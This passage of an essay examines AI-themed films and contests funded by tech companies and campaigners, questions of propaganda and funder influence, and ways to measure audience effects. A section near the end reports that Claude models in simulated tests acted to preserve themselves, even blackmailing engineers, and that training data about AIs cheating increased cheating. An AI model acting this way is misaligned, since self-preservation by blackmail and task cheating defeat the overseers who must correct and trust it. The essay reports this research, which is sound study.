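Harris also believes that if 99 percent of people understood the basics, they would say, "That doesn't sound good." Researchers could test that prediction. He hopes *The AI Doc* will do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) did for climate change. The economist Grant Jacobsen found that in the two months after the 2006 film's release, purchases of carbon offsets (payments to cancel out one's own emissions) rose by about 50 percent in areas within ten miles of a showing, relative to other areas. But he found little evidence that these buyers bought offsets again a year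 later. If *The AI Doc* works the same way, its campaigners will need to have something for people to do within weeks.

### Films that technology companies pay for

AI companies pay for films about AI, and Google's programme is the clearest case. In April 2025, Google announced AI on Screen, an 18-month programme to commission short films with the talent and production company Range Media Partners. In *A short film program to explore AI on screen*, Google invited stories, including thrillers, about the "emotional and ethical dilemmas" of living with intelligent machines, and said some of the shorts might become features. The announcement doesn't include a budget or identify who approves the final script.

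In the first film, *Sweetwater*, a dead celebrity's son visits his childhood home and meets a hologram of his mother. Book and Film Globe's *Google’s AI Oscar-Bait Is Not the Only Place* calls the hologram "slightly glitchy" and says the film exists because Google wants AI to seem less threatening. At the time, the film had shown only in limited engagements, so it can't have changed many people's minds.

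AI on Screen belongs to a larger partnership with Range called 100 Zeros. Infobae's *Google ingresa en Hollywood con una misión* (2026) lists the partnership's aims: to influence how technology, especially Google's own, appears on screen, to experiment with new kinds of entertainment, and to build relationships with talent. One of its series, made for phones, follows a woman who films her search for love on an Android phone. Google's Jonathan Zepp told the reporter that portrayals of technology are often a little misinformed and that society would benefit from accurate ones. He has a point about accuracy, but the choice of an Android phone suggests that Google also wants to promote its own products.

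Viewers may not know who paid for a film. 100 Zeros also contributed to the horror film *Cuckoo* (2024), but its name appeared only in the credits (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A viewer would have to know that a googol is a 1 followed by 100 zeros to guess the connection to Google.

Google also backed the Future Vision XPRIZE, a $3.5 million contest for hopeful science-fiction films that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis launched in March 2026. Entrants submitted a three-minute trailer or short film. In *XPrize's Peter Diamandis Funds Films to Challenge Hollywood's Dystopian Narrative* (2026), Diamandis told the Observer that growing fear of AI would lead to serious social unrest. The contest's donors included technology investors, who would have their own reasons to want less fear of AI.

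*The Gifted* won the Future Vision XPRIZE from more than 2,500 entries, according to Newsroom America's *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026). In the film, an 11-year-old boy recreates his dead mother's voice in code, and what emerges quietly looks after the whole town. The director gets $100,000 in cash and $2.5 million towards a feature. An Albanian report, *Filmi i shkurtër i prodhuar me AI «The Gifted» fiton garën inauguruese*, says the larger sum is an equity investment, which would normally give the investor a share in the film. It also says the jury included a Google vice-president and Rod Roddenberry, whose father created *Star Trek*. Roddenberry was also one of the contest's sponsors. After complaints about the judging and some of the videos, XPRIZE promised in *Lights, Camera, Moonshot* to take a more active role in the final rounds.

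In two of the best-funded hopeful works about AI, a dead mother comes back as software. They may be touching, but they are mostly about private grief. A feature version of *The Gifted* could do more if it showed who owns the mother's voice and what happens when half the town wants her switched off.

A company can also influence which stories people see by withholding one. Infobae reports that Amazon MGM Studios decided not to release *Artificial*, a scathing drama about OpenAI, a company in which Amazon has invested $50 billion. Studios drop films for many reasons, so the investment doesn't prove why this one was dropped, but it does give the public good reason to ask whether it influenced the decision.

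### Propaganda, or merely dull?

The obvious objection to all these projects is that a story with a fixed conclusion is propaganda. Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest* probably comes closest to that description. It offers more than $100,000 for digital media that spreads the ideas of a single essay and "motivates action in the real world". An artist who disagreed with the essay could enter but would be unlikely to win.

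A story written for a purpose can still be good. Forster said that "The Machine Stops" was a reaction to one of H. G. Wells's heavens, and it has outlasted most of the imagined futures he was answering. But Forster chose his own purpose, and he had no prospect of being paid more for a gloomier ending. A writer commissioned to imagine a hopeful future who discovers halfway through that it doesn't work has to choose between following that discovery and earning the money.

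The Royal Society's project on AI stories concluded that controlling public narratives was neither achievable nor desirable. People who run contests can fairly reply that they are only adding stories that anyone is free to ignore. That reply is convincing when 144 small teams each imagine a different world, but less so when a company that makes AI also pays for films about it and owns a streaming app to show them on.

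Funders with a stake in AI have different aims. The Future of Life Institute wants limits on AI, while Google wants customers for it. The institute has at least funded both hopeful and fearful visions, so it is harder to accuse of promoting only one mood. Vicsek and Pinter warn that hopeful visions can whitewash the agendas of technology firms, or present what suits rich people in rich countries as good for everyone. They recommend having many visions and giving marginalized groups a real say in them. Naming the funder at the start of a film would be an easy first step.

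Commissioned stories can also be dull. Diamandis's model for hopeful science fiction is *Star Trek*, but its writers included dangerous machines. In the 1968 episode "The Ultimate Computer", an experimental computer takes control of the *Enterprise* during an exercise and kills the entire crew of another ship. People watched the series because things kept going wrong in a future that was still worth living in. If a sponsor had removed every such episode to reassure the public, the series would have been much less popular and so would have reassured fewer people.

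### Which stories are missing?

The people calling for new stories want different things. Chubb and colleagues want realistic stories about AI already in use in places such as farms and warehouses. Vicsek and Pinter want more ambitious ones about societies that have changed for the better. The judges of *Superintelligence Imagined* were looking for scientifically accurate warnings.

Realistic stories are the easiest to check. A writer can visit a sorting office and find out what the software does, and the story might help someone whose employer is about to install the same software. But such a story would date quickly, and readers wouldn't learn much from it about machines more intelligent than people.

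One good description of a society that people would like to live in would probably add more than another warning, even an accurate one, because the Budapest students already found disasters easy to picture. More accurate warnings would still correct false expectations. A citizen who has seen *The Great Plan* may at least stop expecting the danger to be a robot with a gun.

Ambitious hopeful stories are the scarcest and arguably the most useful, but they are also the hardest to write honestly. Vicsek and Pinter use the critic Tom Moylan's term "critical utopia" for the kind they have in mind, a story about a better society that still has visible faults. The usual example is Ursula Le Guin's novel *The Dispossessed* (1974), in which a physicist loves his anarchist world but feels stifled by it. A critical utopia about superintelligence would need a similarly conflicted character, perhaps an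 official who thinks the machines have made life much better but is trying to get one of their decisions reversed.

### When machines read the stories

Stories about AI may influence the machines as well as the public, because language models learn from text that includes science fiction. In simulated tests, versions of Claude sometimes acted to preserve themselves, even blackmailing engineers. Infobae reports that Anthropic said in May 2026 that these models seemed to have learned from stories about evil AIs that want to preserve themselves. Controlled experiments give some support to the general idea. In 2025 Anthropic researchers found that a model trained further on documents describing how AIs cheat at their tasks became more inclined to cheat. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Adding documents about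 well-behaved AIs cut the share of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 percent, and adding documents about badly behaved ones raised it. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The models were small by current standards, and the added documents were synthetic texts written for the experiment, so nobody knows how much difference *2001* or hopeful novels would make. Developers can also change what they train a model on, so the chance that a machine might read a warning seems a poor reason to stop publishing it for people.

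### How anyone could tell whether it worked

A randomized experiment, like the one that would test films about superintelligence, could show whether a hopeful commissioned film widens people's imagination. Prize money, numbers of entries and judges' praise don't measure that. One group would watch the hopeful film, and all participants would later describe a good future with machines more intelligent than people. Raters who didn't know which film each person had seen would look for specifics in the descriptions, such as who makes decisions and what people do all day.

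The researchers would also have to check that viewers weren't simply retelling the film. One way is to sort the answers into types and calculate the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of each type, then

variety = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

Suppose that without seeing a film about a kindly machine that looks after a town, 60 percent of people describe help with housework, 20 percent better medicine and 20 percent shorter working hours. After seeing it, 80 percent describe the town, 10 percent housework and 10 percent medicine.

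without the film: 1 − (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.56

with the film: 1 − (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.34

The viewers' answers might be far more detailed, but they would be less varied. The film would have replaced a vague picture with a vivid one, much as *The Terminator* did for disasters. Several different films would be more likely to increase both detail and variety, which is an argument for contests with many winners over a single $2.5 million feature.

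The results published with these contests don't include such a test. The closest evidence is the backcasting study by Köves and colleagues, which found that a structured exercise can produce rich and connected visions of the future. But the participants were AI experts, who probably had more to say than most people to begin with. They were also imagining a future themselves, and an audience that only watches one may get much less from it.
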